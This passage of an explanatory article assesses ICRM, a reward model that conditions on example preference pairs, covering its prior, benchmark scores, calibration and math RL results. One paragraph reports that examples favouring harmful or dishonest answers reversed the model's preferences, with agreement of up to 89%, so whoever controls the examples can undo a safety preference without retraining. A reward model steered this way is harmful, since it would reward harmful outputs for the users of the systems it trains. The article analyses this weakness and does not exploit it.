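The formula also gives a reason for caution about τ, which depends only on the number of examples and on λ, a value the researchers choose. This remains true if people disagree about the pair. If a share q of them prefer A, the best belief is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + qN/λ and 1 + (1 − q)N/λ, which still sum to 2 + N/λ. At the optimum, eight examples that settle the question therefore give the same τ as eight irrelevant ones. A trained network may depart from this optimum, but the loss does not directly train it to recognise informative examples.

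Hong and colleagues trained the model on preference data from Skywork and tested it on RM-Bench, which covers chat, safety, code and mathematics. The four-billion-parameter version averaged 60.5% with one example, 67.6% with eight and 70.8% with 64. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 70.2% without any examples. With 64 examples, the adjustable model matched this fixed model but had no clear lead over it.

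Its advantage is that it can reverse its preferences to match the examples. When the examples favoured more harmful or dishonest answers, the model increasingly followed them, agreeing with up to 89% of the reversed labels. This is useful for studying different standards, but it also lets anyone who controls the examples reverse a safety preference without retraining the reward model.

The researchers also reversed only a fraction of the examples and measured how often the model followed the reversed preference on human-written moral dilemmas. With 64 examples, this frequency differed by an average of 0.076 from the fraction reversed. They call this calibration, but it measures how often the model makes a particular choice, not whether its stated probabilities are correct. If 70% of people prefer A in every pair, a model that maximizes accuracy would always predict A and would do badly on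 this measure.

A separate test on safety comparisons suggests that the prior helps. With 32 training examples, the average error was 0.25 without the KL penalty, 0.14 with a fixed penalty and 0.10 with a penalty that weakened as examples were added. A model trained on the same examples with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss had an error of 0.26, so the Beta distribution alone made little difference.

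Hong and colleagues also trained a policy with 1.7 billion weights to solve mathematics problems. The reward model took eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to other problems as input. The reward for a candidate solution was its utility multiplied by a function of its evidence value.

| Reward used for training | Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 37.2% |
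| Program that checks the final answer | 50.4% |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry model | 51.4% |
| ICRM, λ = 0.5 | 50.2% |
| ICRM, λ = 0.1 | 53.8% |

The best version beat the answer-checking program by 3.4 points, but the version with λ = 0.5 did slightly worse than the program. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about two points. The ordinary reward model used a different, larger language model, so comparing against it does not isolate the effect of the new loss.

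ICRM needs only one reward model, but that model has to process the examples as well as the answer, which makes its input much longer. Hong and Tang work at the digital bank Nubank and Wang at Google. They tested the method on openly released models and do not report using it in either company's products.
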